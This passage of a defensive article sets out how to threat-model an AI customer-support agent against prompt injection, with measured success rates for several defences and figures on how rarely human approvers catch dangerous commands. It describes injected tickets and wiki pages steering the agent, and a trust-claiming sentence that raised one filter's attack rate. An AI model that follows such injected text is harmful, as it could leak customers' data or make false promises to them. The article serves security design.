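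The support desk can easily use fixed values for its shipping tool. Ordinary code reduces each of the tool's answers to a date and one of five statuses: in transit, out for delivery, delivered, delayed or not found. The shipping company can still report a lost parcel as delivered, but it could have misled a support worker the same way before the support desk had an agent.

The company also allows only the parcel number to be sent to the shipping tool. For tools that need more complicated requests, Li and Xu built a program that removes unnecessary private details from a call or makes them less specific. On their own scale, this reduced privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the calls remained valid. Permitting a single field is still safer when the task allows it, because the program's default classifier recognised only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, and the program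 is not designed to stop prompt injection.

### Protection and lost usefulness

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares several defences on the same tasks. In the paper's own system, also called ATrust, a small model filters outside text and passes on only the parts the task needs. The table shows ATrust's results with GPT-4o alongside those for the two methods described earlier. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

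| Source | Defence and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Fixed values, shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Fixed values, scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Fixed values, bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| Ji and colleagues | SEAgent, AgentDojo for attacks and API-Bank for usefulness | 39.14% → 0% | 72.97% → 68.29% (correct tool calls) |
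| Zhang and Lu | CaMeL, AgentDojo | 46.71% → 0% | 70.86% → 33.88% |
| Zhang and Lu | CaMeL, AgentDyn | 37.80% → 0% | 53.33% → 0% |
| Zhang and Lu | ATrust, AgentDojo | 46.71% → 1.21% | 70.86% → 79.12% |
| Zhang and Lu | ATrust, AgentDyn | 37.80% → 4.37% | 53.33% → 63.33% |

The three groups of researchers used different models and tasks, so a small difference between their figures means little. Most of the models are also old, and newer ones might lose less. But CaMeL's two results, from the same researchers and the same model, show how much the loss depends on the task. AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to follow a harmless instruction from outside, which CaMeL's design prevents. Before choosing a strict separation, a company should find out how often outside text has to determine the agent's next step.

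ATrust preserves usefulness but lets a small share of attacks succeed. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 3.61% of the time. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence claiming that the information could be trusted, the rate rose to 12.11%. An attacker can try to persuade ATrust because a model decides what to let through. ATrust may still be worth using to make attacks rarer, but a reviewer who assumes that the attacker controls every model could not count it as a limit.

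### What people catch when they approve actions

A company can also require a person to approve each risky action. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. But people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

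Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a support worker dealing with real customers. The decline during long sessions is more likely to apply to support workers too. Outside the experiment, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People may reject a plan because they want something else, but they at least seem to read it. One approval for a complete piece of work may therefore be a better check than fifty approvals for its steps.

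Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients is much like the support worker's job, and closer to it than approving computer commands is. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a small 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

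Reviewing drafts also takes time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (a 2025 study of 75 health professionals) found that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to each doctor's way of communicating reduced editing by 26%. But a worker who rarely has to correct drafts may read them less carefully.

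The support desk should therefore treat the worker's check as a partial limit and measure how often it catches errors. The company can occasionally put a deliberate error in a draft, count how many workers notice it, and have software block that reply from reaching a customer.

### Sixteen pairs at the support desk

The agent can now do only four things: read this ticket, read this customer's record, read the wiki, and draft a reply that a worker sends. With the same four sources, there are now 16 pairs instead of 24.

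| Action | Customer's ticket | Wiki pages | Shipping tool | Support worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this ticket | Allowed | New | Closed | Allowed |
| Read this customer's record | Allowed | New | Closed | Allowed |
| Read the wiki | New | Allowed | Closed | Allowed |
| Draft a reply | New | New | Closed | Allowed |

The company allowed seven of the pairs before it had an agent. Support workers could do all four things, employees could read the wiki, and customers could see their own ticket and record. The other nine pairs are new. Reducing the shipping tool's output to fixed values removed four of them, and the company still has to decide on the remaining five.

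| New pair | Choice | What the company does | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leads the agent to read the wiki | Remove | Gives the agent only pages that customers may see | Wiki administrator |
| A ticket affects the draft | Watch | Flags promises of money and measures how many errors workers catch | Head of support |
| A wiki page leads the agent to read this ticket | Accept | Nothing more for now | Lead developer |
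| A wiki page leads the agent to read this customer's record | Limit | Gives the agent only the fields it needs for replies | Database owner |
| A wiki page affects the draft | Limit | Gives the agent only approved copies of pages | Head of support |

The wiki decision prevents a ticket from leading the agent to copy a confidential page into a reply. It also makes some drafts worse, because internal notes about known faults can help answer a customer. Workers can still look up these notes themselves.

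The company can't stop tickets from affecting drafts, since a reply has to respond to what the customer wrote, but it can limit the damage. Ordinary code removes links and images before a worker opens the draft, and takes the recipient's address from the customer's record. Any private data that gets into a reply should then go only to the customer it concerns. The remaining danger is a false statement, such as a promise of a refund, so software flags any mention of money for closer reading.

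An employee who isn't allowed to see tickets could write a wiki page telling the agent to read one. The agent would read the ticket anyway and can put its contents only in a reply to the customer who filed it, so the lead developer accepts this pair. If the agent were later allowed to write to the wiki, that employee might read the contents there, and the developer would have to reconsider.

Customer records need more protection because they may contain payment details, which the agent doesn't need for its replies. The last pair lets any wiki editor influence what the agent tells customers. Under the new limit, an edit reaches the agent only after someone on the support team approves it. That person could still miss a carefully worded instruction.

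### A record for each assumption

These decisions create new assumptions. The credential for each ticket is safe only if the company identifies the sender correctly, and the smaller wiki is safe only if somebody sorts its pages correctly. Each assumption needs a record, and Adam Shostack's template is a good basis for one. The two records here are invented.

| Field | Sender's identity | Wiki pages |
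|---|---|---|
| What is assumed | The system matches every ticket to the customer who sent it | Every page the agent can read is suitable for customers |
| Impact if wrong | The agent may send one customer's data to another | A customer may receive confidential information |
| Who checks | Owner of the ticket system | Wiki administrator |
| When | Every three months, and after any change to how customers log in | Before adding a page, and after every edit |

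The record should also state the decision and link to the setting or test that supports it. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for web standards developers, similarly asks where a group has documented its response to each threat. The person responsible must be able to carry out the check. For example, the owner of the ticket system can send a test ticket in another customer's name and see which record the credential opens, whereas "Confirm that identification is secure" is too vague to act on.

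### Events that reopen a decision

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* values "continuous refinement over a single delivery". In practice, people need to know what should make them look again. For an agent, there are five main events:

- **A new tool** usually adds both an action and a source, because its results enter the agent's input. At the support desk, one such tool would increase the table from 16 pairs to 25.
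- **A new permission** can appear without any change to the agent, for example when an administrator adds rights to a group that includes its account.
- **A new source** may be a new group of writers, such as contractors who receive editing rights to the wiki.
- **A new model** leaves the table unchanged but makes the earlier prompt injection tests out of date.
- **A newly connected agent** brings with it everyone who can write to its own sources.

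An accepted assumption that nobody reopens stays in force after the facts behind it have changed, much like the stored permission decisions in the agencies' scenario. None of the organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied had software to prompt a new review, but a company can build a simple version for an agent. It keeps a list of the approved model, tools, tool versions, permissions and connections, and ordinary code blocks the agent from starting if anything differs from the list. Somebody then has to review the change before the agent can work again.

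This will sometimes stop the agent because of a harmless update, and workers will have to write their own replies until someone approves the update. The list also can't detect every relevant change. For instance, if the company starts letting customers forward tickets to one another, the agent's settings will stay the same. The records therefore also need regular review dates.

### How an outsider can judge the work

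An auditor or a colleague from another department can check samples of the work without repeating all of it. They should choose the samples themselves so that the team can't pick only the best examples.

1. Pick a permission from the agent's live account and ask which part of the task needs it.
2. Pick an access that the company says it removed, and try to use it with the agent's credential.
3. Pick a limit and ask whether it would still work if an attacker controlled the model.
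4. Pick an accepted assumption and ask its owner what would happen if it were false. If the owner has never heard of it, nobody has really accepted it.
5. Connect a harmless new tool to the test copy and see whether the agent stops or someone receives an alert.

The company has finished this round when every new pair has a decision, every decision has an owner and a date for its next check, and the samples pass. It may still have missed a false assumption. The outsider can look for one by choosing a sentence from the agent's input and asking who could have written it. If anyone who could have written it is missing from the list of sources, the company has more pairs to review.

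### Whether the review takes too long

A developer might connect an agent in an afternoon, while a review needs time from the owners of five systems. Meanwhile, customers wait longer for replies the agent could have drafted. The limits also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. A team under pressure may decide to launch first and tighten the permissions later, but organisations rarely go back to tighten them, according to Illumio's Nandakumara.

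The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and adding access and independence in stages. An organisation should evaluate the agent throughout and remove access if it fails. Limiting access at first also makes the initial review much smaller. At the support desk, four of the five remaining pairs involve the wiki. If the first version can't read the wiki, the company has to decide on only one new pair, a customer's ticket affecting the draft.

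The first version could therefore answer only questions about deliveries, using just the ticket and the parcel's status. It would not need customer records, so even a successful attack could not reveal them. Workers would look up anything else, as they did before. The company could add access to customer records once it had tested the credentials, and to the wiki once somebody had sorted its pages.

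Each expansion should depend on evidence, such as how many planted errors the workers caught and whether the system refused any unexpected requests. A month without incidents is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody tried to attack the agent. If the company later wants the agent to issue refunds, it must add a fifth action to the table and decide, this time deliberately, whether a customer's ticket should be able to trigger a payment.
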